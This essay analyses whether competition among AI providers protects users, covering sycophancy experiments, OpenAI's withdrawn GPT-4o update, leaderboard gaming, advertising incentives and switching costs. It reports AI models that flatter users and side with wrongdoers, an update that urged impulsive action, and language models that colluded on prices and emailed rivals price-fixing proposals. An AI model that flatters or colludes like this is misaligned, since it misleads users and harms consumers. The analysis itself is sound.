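Two companies' models could make the same arithmetic mistakes and still steer users towards different products. They could also write very different poems while both encouraging users to spend more time with them. The similarity of models' answers is therefore better evidence about misalignment caused by technical error than about misalignment caused by a company's interests.

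Some of those interests offset each other. If Google's system favours Google's cloud service and Amazon's favours Amazon's, the two biases can cancel, as the drug companies' did. Other interests don't cancel because all the companies share them. Every AI company gains when people rely on AI for a task they would do better themselves, and none has a commercial reason to tell them so. This bias is like the drug companies' shared preference for drugs over rest, and it harms users most where AI is least useful to them.

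The companies may differ more in their politics. Collina and colleagues cite press reports that xAI trained its Grok model against "woke" ideas and that chatbots on the social network Gab had instructions to deny the Holocaust. Their tests on OpinionQA also suggest that models express different opinions, since a good fit to some demographic groups depended heavily on particular models.

Differences of this kind help a user only if her views lie between the providers'. If one provider leans left and another right, a user in the middle benefits, but a user to the left of both does not. Adding a provider with extreme views can't undo market alignment where it already holds, because that provider can be given zero weight. It may also extend the guarantee to users who would otherwise lack it. But on a question of fact, a user gains nothing from a provider that wants her to believe a falsehood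 unless another provider is trying equally hard to move her belief in the opposite direction.

Kim and colleagues encourage leaderboard developers to track how alike models are, since leaderboards already hold the models' answers needed to do so. Measuring companies' aims would take different tests, such as comparing which products and policies each system recommends when the facts are the same.

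### Whether competition creates variety

If existing providers are too alike, a newcomer might profit by being different. In Raghavan's model of when this happens, the competitors are people who use AI tools to produce content, such as writers, and each earns less when others produce the same kind of content.

Suppose several writers use the same tool and choose between a genre with 1,000 readers and one with 600. Writers in the same genre share its readers equally, and all the writers follow the same strategy. The table shows how often each writer would choose the popular genre in equilibrium, and how often each should choose it for the group to reach as many readers as possible.

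| Writers | Choose the popular genre in equilibrium | Would reach the most readers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 88% | 63% |
| 5 | 65% | 53% |

Competition makes the writers more varied, but less varied than would be best for readers. Raghavan proves that both results hold more generally. A writer who switches to the less popular genre ignores that most of the readers he leaves still have someone to read, while the readers he gains may have had nobody.

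Competition can also change which AI tool is best. A tool that gives excellent but predictable answers may do well alone but badly when rivals use it too. Raghavan tested this by having language models play Scattergories, a word game in which an answer scores only if no other player gives it. The best model depended on the level of competition, and his results suggest that weaker models would keep some of the market. He concludes that the sameness AI produces is unlikely to last in competitive markets.

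That conclusion depends on users valuing novelty. A novelist loses readers if her book resembles everyone else's, but a doctor loses nothing if other doctors receive the same correct advice. The doctor would pay for a different model only if it served her better, and she may not know when it does. Competition might therefore make AI systems more varied in style and subject matter without making their biases offset each other.

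*Market Games for Generative Models* adds platforms between AI developers and users. Developers supply models, platforms choose which model to offer, and users choose the platform that suits them best. Canva, for example, builds other companies' image models into its design software, and its users never choose the underlying model. A platform's payoff from each group of users is its share of the group multiplied by the quality the group receives.

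One of the paper's examples has two platforms and two equally large groups of users. Two models are available at first, and then a third arrives with scores of 0.95 and 0.73.

| | Quality for group A | Quality for group B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Model 2 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Model 3 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

With only the first two models, one platform offers model 1 and serves group A, while the other offers model 2 and serves group B. The average quality for users is 0.85. When model 3 becomes available, the first platform switches to it. The second platform would then earn 0.40 by keeping model 2 and serving only group B, but 0.42 by offering model 3 and sharing both groups, so it switches too. Average quality falls to 0.84. It would have risen to 0.875 if the second platform had kept model 2.

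The new model is better on average than either of the old ones, but it leaves the market with one model instead of two and group B worse off. The paper also shows that platforms tend to converge on the same model when one group of users dominates. Every platform can offer the same model in equilibrium if the largest group makes up two thirds of users and the model's lead with that group is as big as the largest difference between it and any other model for everyone else. Adding platforms doesn't reliably help, since they may all choose the same model or keep switching.

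The platforms in this model want users but don't care what those users do, so the results concern variety in quality rather than in aims. They still suggest caution in counting providers, because dozens of AI products may run on a handful of models and inherit the same errors. But a platform can also add its own bias, since So's experiment with safety reports showed that instructions alone can change a model's advice. Two products built on the same model could therefore have different commercial biases while sharing all of the model's technical ones.

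## Can users tell good help from bad?

Providers whose biases offset each other will still serve a user badly if she can't tell which of them is helping her. For example, a drug company has no reason to make its advice more reliable if the doctor who uses it won't notice.

Collina and colleagues' first theorem assumes that the user knows every provider's conversation rule and always makes the best use of that knowledge. A person choosing a chatbot would have to know how each one would reply to any question in any circumstances, including when it would leave something out. Most people instead try a few questions and listen to friends or reviewers. Often they can't check the advice even afterwards. A patient who recovers, for example, doesn't know whether another treatment would have worked faster.

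### A user who sometimes picks the worse option

Collina and colleagues relax part of this assumption by letting the user make mistakes when she acts. They use quantal response, a model from behavioural economics in which better actions are more likely but never certain. If *μ*(*a*) is the utility she expects from action *a*, she chooses it with probability

e^(*λμ*(*a*)) ÷ (the sum of e^(*λμ*(*a*′)) over all actions *a*′).

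This is the softmax formula. When *λ* is zero she chooses at random, and as *λ* grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action. A doctor who knows that drug A suits her patient expects 0.7 from it and 0.3 from drug B. She prescribes drug A 83% of the time if *λ* is 3.9 and 99.6% if it is 13.9.

The user's mistakes make the theorem easier to prove. A judge who always picks the better verdict can switch from conviction to acquittal after a tiny change in the evidence, and the defence attorney exploited this with a blunt test. Under quantal response, the user's behaviour changes gradually, so if two providers tell her nearly the same thing, she acts in nearly the same way with either. The proof relies on this gradual change because it compares what happens when each provider in turn switches to a more helpful rule.

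The user also reports her beliefs honestly. In every round, she tells each system the utility she currently expects from each action, and a system that follows the same rule replies with its own estimates. Collina and colleagues rely on Scott Aaronson's 2005 result that two parties who start from the same prior and keep exchanging estimates like this will come to agree.

A doctor and an AI system may agree without having learned anything. Suppose that half of all patients carry one gene and half, independently, carry another. Drug A works for patients with both genes or neither, and drug B works for everyone else. The doctor has a patient's test result for the first gene, and the system has the result for the second. Each estimates a 50% chance that drug A will work, so they agree at once, even though the two results together would show which drug works.

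The theorem rules out such cases by assuming that the two parties' sources of information are substitutes. Roughly, the doctor's evidence must improve a prediction less when the system's evidence is already known. Two noisy readings of the same patient's blood pressure would usually meet this condition. Collina and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable in many settings, but it can fail when each side holds a different part of the information needed, which is when a consultation would be most valuable.

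Under these assumptions and market alignment, Theorem 5 guarantees the user at least the first-best utility minus four losses. In the formulas below, *ζ* is how closely the parties' estimates must agree, and *δ* is the probability that they don't. The number of rounds required is 3 × the number of actions ÷ (*ζ*²*δ*).

The figures in the table are a worked example of this bound with two actions, a *ζ* of 10⁻⁹ and a *δ* of 0.01. The paper itself doesn't calculate values for the bound.

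| Source of loss | Formula | If *λ* is 3.9 | If *λ* is 13.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Providers' combined misalignment | 2*ε* | 2*ε* | 2*ε* |
| Errors in the user's estimates | 2(10*ζ*^(1/3) + *δ*) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Differences in her behaviour depending on which provider switches | e^(40*λζ*^(1/3)) − 1 + *δ* | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| Her random choices | ln(actions) ÷ *λ* | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Total before misalignment | | 0.40 | 0.84 |

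The conversation would need about 6 × 10²⁰ rounds, which would take 19 trillion years at one round a second. Even then, a user with a *λ* near 14, who rarely makes a mistake, could lose 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1 before counting any misalignment. With a *λ* of about 3.9, which gives the smallest total for this *ζ* and *δ*, she could still lose 0.40. With fewer than about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ rounds, the theorem guarantees nothing, whatever the values of *λ* and *δ*.

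Theorem 5 therefore shows that, with a suitable *λ*, the possible loss shrinks towards 2*ε* as conversations grow longer, but it gives no usable guarantee for a conversation of realistic length. Real conversations might do far better than the formula suggests, because the formula covers the worst case and because a system can state a fact outright instead of trading estimates.

### A user who misjudges her providers

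Under quantal response, the user's beliefs are also correct. She knows which drug is better but occasionally prescribes the other one. But if a user trusts fluent answers too much, her mistakes always favour the same providers, which gives them a reason to exploit her trust.

Theorem 6, in which the user picks one provider after a trial, can be extended to allow small mistakes of this kind, although the extension is not in the paper. Suppose she misjudges the value of each provider's rule by at most *η* but makes the best use of whichever provider she picks. At worst, she overrates her present provider by *η* and underrates a better one by *η*. So if she is getting less than the benchmark minus 2*η*, any provider can still get her to pick it by switching to the user-optimal rule. The rest of the proof works as before, so she gets at least the benchmark minus the larger of 2*ε* and 2*η*.

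When the doctor's mistakes are larger, one of the two drug companies can keep her while giving her worse advice than the other. Full advice is worth 0.70 to her and no advice is worth 0.54. Suppose company B's model writes so well that she overrates it by 0.07, and she underrates company A's model by the same amount. Company B can then keep her with a model that wrongly recommends drug B for half of the patients who need drug A. That model is worth 0.58 to her but seems to be worth 0.65. Perfect advice from company A seems to be worth only 0.63, so company A can't win her back by being more accurate.

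### Why people like advisers who agree with them

There is good evidence that people misjudge advice about their own conduct in a consistent direction. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 AI models for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. They found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average.

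Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum and read a reply that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or opposed them. The table shows how much difference the supportive version made, in points on a seven-point scale.

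| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the advice's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the supportive version more. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI. Those told it came from an AI rated the advice lower, but it influenced them just as much.

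Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in an earlier preprint of the paper with the same title, report the most direct evidence on whether users could tell the supportive chatbot from the critical one. Participants described the supportive chatbot with words such as "objective" and "fair", and they mentioned objectivity about as often after talking to it as after talking to the critical one.

The experiments had no neutral adviser, partly because participants often took neutral replies as approval. According to the preprint, the researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, so neither judged the case on its merits. People may have disliked the critical chatbot because it condemned them regardless of what they said. It is also unclear how much the supportive chatbot raised their confidence and how much the critical one lowered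 it. In the third experiment, no outside panel had judged the conflicts, so some participants may have been right.

Each participant also saw only one version. Someone who used two chatbots side by side might notice that one of them always agreed with her. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may change once people can see the sycophancy, but did not test this. People may also not act on what they said about using the adviser again.

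### The update OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI made a similar mistake with much more data than any user has. On April 24, 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update four days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

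OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Before the launch, the new version did well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. In its first statement, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

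This episode also offers some evidence that users can tell good help from bad. OpenAI monitored the update and users' comments about it for two days, and by then the problem was clear. Many people using the same model may together notice a problem that a small trial missed.

However, the flattery in this case was unusually obvious. Cheng and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the update, and it sided with the writer in all four disputes they used in their experiments. They picked those disputes for that reason, so the result doesn't measure how often the model sided with writers, but it shows that an ordinary version could support a writer whom most readers thought was wrong, in a single reply that gave her no sign of a wider pattern.

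### How companies can game a ranking

A user who doubts her own impressions can consult a public ranking. One of the most influential is Chatbot Arena, whose visitors enter a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The Arena converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same form as quantal response. The larger a model's lead over another, the more likely voters are to prefer it, and a 100-point lead corresponds to about 64% of the votes.

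Hiding the models' names prevents voters from favouring a familiar brand. But voters still judge only what they can see in an answer, so even an honest ranking can reward visible quality over hidden quality.

The scores may also mislead. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the Arena had let some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

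To see how much this could help, the researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

Arena, which runs the ranking, replied that the two scores for the identical model were within the expected margin of error, and that any provider could submit as many private versions as Arena had capacity for. The point about error is correct but doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only the best of several noisy scores benefits from the noise. Each score in the test had a margin of error of about 21 points. With that margin, a company that entered 27 identical models and published the highest score would gain about 20 points on average by luck alone. Further votes on the published model would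 gradually remove this advantage.

Singh and colleagues estimate larger gains from simulations in which the versions actually differ. But their figures are inconsistent: they report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. Part of any such gain would be genuine, because the company would be choosing a version that voters liked better.

Training on the Arena's data may be a bigger problem for users. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of this data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test made from Arena-style requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model improved little on other tasks. They estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received less than a third. Several of the researchers disclose in the paper that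 they work for Cohere, which competes on the ranking.

The model on the ranking might not be the one that people can use. According to a press report, *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta's Maverick model reached second place in April 2025, although users found it worse than some models ranked below it. Meta may have entered a different version from the public one, tuned for conversation.

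Criticism may have improved the ranking. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said it planned improvements after discussions with the researchers. By September 2025, its policy was to list only generally available models and to keep a public log of changes to its methods. These rules address the Maverick problem more directly than they address training on the Arena's data.

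### Trials, tests and second opinions

An employer can judge AI systems more carefully than a visitor to the Arena. It can hide the systems' names, test them on past cases with known answers, and measure results instead of impressions. A careful trial may also help people who never run one, because a company that sells everyone the same model has to improve it for everyone in order to win the employer's contract.

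Good trials need many cases, however. If one system is right 90% of the time and another 85%, an employer would need about 680 cases for each system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If a dangerous error occurs once in 1,000 answers, the employer would need about 3,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing one. A large hospital might be able to run trials this large, but a small clinic probably couldn't.

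OpenAI also ran a trial before the April launch, and it misled the company because it measured what users liked. An employer that only asks its staff which system they prefer could make the same mistake. OpenAI released the update over two days, so an employer that had run a trial the month before would have learned little about the model its staff were now using.

Independent evaluators can spread the cost of testing over many users. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models and found a pattern that no user could have seen in her own conversations. They published the datasets so that others could repeat the test. OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process before April 2025 and later said it was adding one. Measuring a hidden fault, as Petri does, gives companies more reason to fix it.

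Such tests can go out of date quickly. Cheng and colleagues tested their models between March and August 2025, but *Science* published the results in March 2026, when some of the companies had newer models. Companies can also train their models to do well on a known test. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that some models may have overfitted to the formats and subjects popular on Chatbot Arena. Evaluators can keep their questions secret to prevent this, but then it is harder for outsiders to check whether the questions are good.

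A user can also ask one model to check another. Cheng and colleagues used GPT-4o, one of the models they were testing, to label the replies in their study. Their preprint reports that it agreed closely with human annotators on whether a reply openly approved or disapproved of what the user had done. A model can therefore detect a fault that sometimes appears in its own replies. But GPT-4o did not reliably distinguish neutral replies from those that approved only by implication, for example by helping with a plan without questioning it. A user would also find this kind of approval hard to notice.

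A second opinion is worth less if both models tend to make the same mistakes, as models from different companies often do. Suppose two models each wrongly take a user's side 51% of the time, as the 11 models did on average with the Reddit posts. If their errors were independent, both would support her in 26% of cases and they would disagree in 50%. If their errors were correlated, they would both support her more often and disagree less often. Both would also rely on her own account of the dispute. When they disagree, she learns that her case is open to question, but she still has to decide which to believe.

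## Do providers compete for the right thing, and keep competing?

In the model that Collina and colleagues use, a provider gains nothing just from winning the user's business. But companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic earn money when people use their systems, and usually earn nothing when someone gets the same advice from a rival.

### When winning the user is the prize

Collina and colleagues do not include revenue in their proof, but adding it shows what changes. If a provider switches to the user-optimal rule, the user still gets at least the aligned-provider benchmark, because that depends only on her own choices. It also remains true that no provider gains by switching in equilibrium, once its payoff includes revenue. But market alignment covers only the providers' interest in what she does, so averaging their payoffs no longer gives her utility. If *L*ᵢ is the revenue that provider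 *i* would lose by switching, measured on the same scale as its utility, the theorem guarantees her only

benchmark − 2*ε* − (*w*₁*L*₁ + … + *w*ₖ*L*ₖ).

If a provider earns more by keeping people talking than by solving their problems, its *L* is positive and the guarantee falls. If better advice attracts customers, *L* is negative and the guarantee rises towards the full benchmark.

Revenue can even remove a bias that all the providers share. In an earlier example, two companies both wanted the doctor to prescribe drugs when some patients needed only rest. Each company's payoff was 0.92 if both models stayed silent and 0.88 if she learned the truth, so silence was an equilibrium. Now suppose she picks one system after a trial and pays its owner a fee worth 0.05. The company she turned down can win her business by revealing the truth, which raises its payoff from 0.92 to 0.93. A smaller fee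 would also work if companies can improve their advice in small steps, because a slight improvement wins the whole fee and barely lowers the company's payoff from her decisions.

As before, the fee has to go to the company that serves her best, not the one she likes most.

### Three simulated markets

Collina and colleagues simulated the no-fee game in which the user picks one provider. They used three tables of utilities. Two are invented, and each has three states, three or four actions and five providers. The third is the market of film fans mentioned earlier. It has six providers, its states are six genres, and its actions are the three most-rated films in each genre.

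The user knows nothing and receives one recommendation. Each provider starts with the recommendations it would make without rivals, and the user picks the provider that is best for her. The rejected providers then take turns looking for an offer that would be better both for her and for themselves. This process, called best-response dynamics, stops when none of them can find one. The researchers also searched all possible equilibria for the worst one for the user. They could limit the search to cases where all providers make the same offer, because an equilibrium is still an equilibrium if the rejected providers copy the winner.

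In the second table, each state has one right action, worth 0.92 to the user, and wrong actions worth 0.10. A safe action is always worth 0.78. Provider 1 gets 0.95 from the right action in state 1, 0.10 from the right action in the other two states, and 0.70 from the safe action in any state. Providers 2 and 3 have the same payoffs, but with states 2 and 3 respectively in place of state 1. If the states are equally likely, the user gets the following in the worst equilibrium.

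| Providers in the market | States in which she gets the right action | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | State 1 | 0.83 |
| 1 and 2 | States 1 and 2 | 0.87 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | All three | 0.92 |

Provider 2 would prefer to recommend the right action only in state 2, but that would just match provider 1's offer. It has to recommend the right action in both states to win the user, and doing so still raises its payoff from 0.50 to 0.58. Provider 3 then gains by recommending the right action in every state.

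A fee could have the same effect as the third provider. With only providers 1 and 2 in the market, the rejected one could offer to give the right answer in state 3 as well, but its payoff would fall from 0.58 to 0.38. It would make that offer if winning the user were worth more than 0.20.

Across the three tables, adding a second provider usually produced a significant gain, and the user did better when *ε* was lower. In the MovieLens table, best-response dynamics led to a better result than the worst equilibrium for about a quarter of the provider groups.

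In the simulations, the user always got at least what the theorem guarantees, as she would in any correct simulation. The simulations are more useful for showing that a simple process of offers and counter-offers can reach an equilibrium. They can't show how large the gains would be in a real market, where users ask a chatbot an enormous range of questions and no provider knows its rivals' payoffs. They also score each rule as if the user always followed its recommendations. With providers 1 and 2, the winning system recommends the safe action only in state 3, so a user who knew the rule could infer the state from that recommendation and choose the right action herself.

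### What AI companies earn money from

Usage fees brought in $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, and subscriptions brought in the rest, according to Digiday's *Anthropic’s ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing*. A customer on a usage contract pays more when Claude, Anthropic's AI system, does more work, so the company gains from a long answer even if a short one would have been as good. A flat subscription has the opposite effect, because a heavy user costs more to serve but pays the same until she reaches her usage limit.

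Business customers have some protection against unnecessary usage because they see the bill. According to Digiday's *Anthropic says no to ads but Wall Street may have other ideas*, Anthropic warns in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that many of these customers can cut their usage or leave at short notice. A company that measures what it gets for its money can therefore cut usage that isn't worth the price. Users of a free chatbot pay nothing, so its owner must either hope they will subscribe or find another way to earn money from them.

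### Advertising in ChatGPT

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test adverts on ChatGPT's free tier and on Go, its $8-a-month subscription. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the company promised to label adverts clearly, keep them separate from answers and never let them influence what ChatGPT tells people. It also said it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. During the test, it would not place adverts near conversations about health or politics.

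OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9. Its *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that the system matches adverts to the current conversation, past chats and the user's earlier reactions to adverts. People on the free tier can opt out if they accept fewer free messages a day.

In *Claude is a space to think*, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of adverts. It gives the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant without adverts would explore possible causes such as stress or habits, while one with adverts would also have a reason to look for something to sell her. Anthropic argues that even adverts kept apart from the answers would reward a company for longer and more frequent conversations, although the most useful conversation might be short. It also says that Claude's only incentive is to give a helpful answer, which goes too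 far because usage fees can also reward longer work.

OpenAI's promises, if kept, would hold the advertising part of *L* close to zero, because a more helpful answer would cost the company little advertising revenue. Their success depends partly on how much money is at stake. By August 31, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), adverts were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year from a service with more than a billion weekly users. That is less than $1 per user a year, while a year of Go costs $96. For now, OpenAI could lose more by driving away one subscriber than it earns from adverts on 90 average users.

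This average will probably rise. Digiday's *In graphic detail* cites estimates that only 43% of eligible users in America and 28% in Mexico were seeing adverts. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the total at 89 countries and reported that over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. Many of them may only have been experimenting; AdExchanger's *ChatGPT Ads Is Expanding To New Markets And Exploring New Ad Formats* cites an estimate of about 60,000 active advertisers early that month.

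OpenAI reports that most advertising campaigns now use bids for clicks or bids aimed at results such as sales. The company's income therefore depends increasingly on what users do after seeing an advert, which makes it more like the drug company in the model. Rival advertisers' interests may partly cancel out, as the drug companies' did, but they all want the user to buy something, and nobody pays for adverts that advise her to buy nothing.

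AdExchanger also reports that early adverts appeared in a shaded box with "sponsored" prominently at the top, while the latest have no box and a less obvious label at the side. OpenAI told AdExchanger that adverts remain distinct from answers. In September, OpenAI began testing business-sponsored agents, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026), and it plans what it calls "more native" ways for businesses to deal with users.

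None of this shows that an advertiser has influenced an answer. OpenAI said in March that adverts had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users rarely dismissed them. But trust measures can't detect steering that users don't notice. Outsiders could learn more by asking ChatGPT the same questions on tiers with and without adverts and comparing the products it recommends.

Users may not punish a company much for introducing adverts. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* describes a poll of 409 people who use AI to answer questions, in which 83% said they would keep using free tiers that carried adverts. Forrester expects about 6% to move to a paid tier. This was a small poll about intentions, and staying could be sensible for someone who finds adverts a minor nuisance.

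Anthropic's promise gives users an alternative, but the promise is not permanent. The company says it will be open about its reasons if it ever needs to revisit the policy. Digiday notes that Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI in 2024, and that Netflix introduced adverts in 2022 after years of dismissing the idea. Anthropic has about $895 billion of computing commitments, and it concedes in its prospectus that free users may never become paying ones. But its business customers value impartial advice, and it seems able to make money without adverts. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company made its first operating profit, of almost $1 billion, between April and June 2026.

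### Could providers agree not to compete?

The theorems describe a game that providers play once, but real companies compete repeatedly, so each can punish a rival for competing too hard. When firms hold back to avoid this punishment, without an explicit agreement, economists call it tacit collusion.

Tacit collusion can't weaken the first theorem's guarantee if providers care only about what the user does and messages are detailed enough to tell her everything. Suppose company A wants company B to keep quiet about which drug each patient needs. Company B can get 0.64 every month by revealing everything, and company A can't punish it for this, because the doctor can't unlearn what company B tells her. Company A can likewise secure 0.76. Any lasting arrangement must therefore give the companies an average of at least 0.70. The doctor's utility equals that average, so she also gets at least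 0.70.

An explicit deal with payments could be more dangerous. Here it would fail, because company A would gain only 0.08 from company B's silence, while company B would lose 0.40. If company A's bias were much larger than company B's, company A could afford to buy that silence.

Fees make tacit collusion easier because a rival can take them away. Suppose *k* providers share a monthly profit that full competition would eliminate. A provider that undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one month, and then competition breaks out and it earns nothing. If it values next month's money at a fraction *δ* of this month's, it will keep to the arrangement when

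*δ* ≥ 1 − 1/*k*.

This is 0.5 for two providers and 0.83 for six. Companies value next month's money almost as highly as this month's, so even six could sustain the arrangement if they noticed undercutting within a month. They would notice a price cut at once, but it might take them much longer to notice that a rival's advice had become more accurate, so colluding over the quality of advice is harder than colluding over prices. But if users can't see the improvement either, providers don't need to collude, because none of them would win customers by improving.

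AI systems may also be good at colluding over prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices for competing firms in simulated markets. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, partly to avoid price wars. Small changes in the wording of their instructions greatly affected how high prices went. In the vending-machine market that Li and colleagues later studied, some models emailed their rivals proposals to fix prices.

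Both experiments concern firms that let AI run their business. AI companies' own prices show little sign of collusion. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026 and Anthropic cut Opus prices by 20% in September. It also cites Morningstar data showing that the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97% since the end of 2024. Falling costs could explain part of this, and low prices don't guarantee good advice. But companies that were successfully avoiding a price war would be unlikely to cut prices this fast.

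### Switching costs and memory

A provider can also escape competition when its users find it hard to leave. Suppose the doctor would lose 0.12 in time and retraining by changing systems. Full advice is worth 0.70 to her, so company B can keep her with advice worth 0.58. If she would lose 0.16, company B could keep her with advice no better than none. When she picks one provider and would lose *s* by switching, her guarantee can fall to the benchmark minus *s*, if *s* is larger than 2*ε*.

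Switching costs may help users at first. A company that expects to keep a customer for years has a reason to offer her a bargain at the start, such as a free service without adverts. The company recovers the expense from her later, when she is less willing to leave.

Each conversation an AI system remembers can make switching to a rival slightly less attractive, because the rival starts without the user's history. Suppose the doctor's present system knows her patients' histories and could give her advice worth 0.70, while a rival without them could offer at most 0.62. The present provider can then let the value of its advice fall to 0.62 without losing her, even if moving her account takes no effort. The same history can also help a provider sell adverts. OpenAI, for example, uses past chats to choose adverts.

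Many businesses that build Claude into their own software can leave quickly, so they seem freer to switch providers than people with long chat histories. Customers also adopt new models quickly. Models less than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's latest quarterly revenue, according to Yeni Şafak. But many of these customers may have moved from one Claude model to the next, so the figure doesn't show how often they change companies.

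### How concentrated the market is

Research described in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026) found that 80% of people who use AI tools had tried ChatGPT, compared with 48% for Google's Gemini and 30% for Microsoft's Copilot. These figures add up to 158%, so at least 29% of users must have tried more than one of the three. This is some evidence that people compare systems, but people who have tried a system may not consult it regularly.

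Software developers spread their work more widely. The developer platform Vercel reported that open-weight models handled more than half of its text traffic in August 2026, up from 13% in April, though Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of spending on the platform. Yeni Şafak also reports an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If that is right, skilled customers will leave a closed provider that serves them much worse than an open model would. A patient or a small clinic may not know how to set up an open model, so the option to switch protects them less.

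Five customers accounted for about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Customers this large can demand careful trials and negotiate hard. Other customers also benefit if they want the same improvements, but a company that sells one model to everyone may give the largest customers priority when needs differ.

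Some providers also have a stake in a rival's success. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* reports that Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and that Google has committed up to $40 billion. Both also sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude and offer competing models. If Google owned a tenth of Anthropic and won a customer from it, Google would bear a tenth of Anthropic's lost profit and lose some of its own income from computing and resale. It would still gain, but less than an unconnected rival would. These investments have also helped Anthropic become a serious competitor, so their overall effect on users could still be good.

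The market might not stay this competitive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic's main plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if this plan fails. If this process favours whoever is already ahead, one company could eventually get far ahead of the rest. Its users would then have no comparable rival to consult, like the judge who heard only the defence attorney.

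### When the model changes after the trial

Even when many providers compete, a user's choice protects her only if the system she chose stays the same. A company can rewrite a model's standing instructions, replace its weights, or send some questions to a cheaper model without changing the product's name or telling anyone. These silent updates weaken the commitment that the theorems assume.

In the drug example, losing commitment removes the whole benefit of competition. Suppose each company can change its model's messages whenever it likes. Each wants the doctor to prescribe its own drug to every patient, so it chooses the message that best promotes that drug, regardless of what the patient needs. The game becomes cheap talk, and the doctor learns nothing useful from it. Even though market alignment holds exactly, she gets 0.54 in every equilibrium, the same as with no advice, compared with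 0.70 under commitment.

Real advice is rarely this unreliable, partly because users can check some of it and partly because a company that loses their trust also loses their money. Suppose company B wins the doctor with a perfect model, then quietly replaces it with one that recommends drug B to half of the patients who need drug A. Its payoff rises from 0.64 to 0.70 a month. When the doctor notices, she moves to company A, whose advice is perfect, and company B's payoff falls back to 0.64, so if she was paying no fee, company B has lost nothing by cheating.

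Now suppose that her business is worth an extra 0.02 a month to company B, and that she would stay for a year unless she noticed the bad advice. If she notices and leaves after *T* months, company B gains 0.06*T* from the bad advice and loses 0.02(12 − *T*) in fees. Cheating benefits company B only if she takes more than three months to notice. So when companies can't commit, revenue also helps by giving them something to lose.

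How quickly users notice a change depends on what kind of change it is. Users noticed the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update within days. They might never notice a system recommending a sponsor's product slightly more often, especially if each user saw only their own conversations.

Customers can restore some commitment themselves. A hospital that downloads an open model can test it and keep using the same weights for as long as it wants, whatever the developer releases next. But it then misses later improvements, and when models are improving quickly, that can be worse for the hospital than accepting a slightly biased update.
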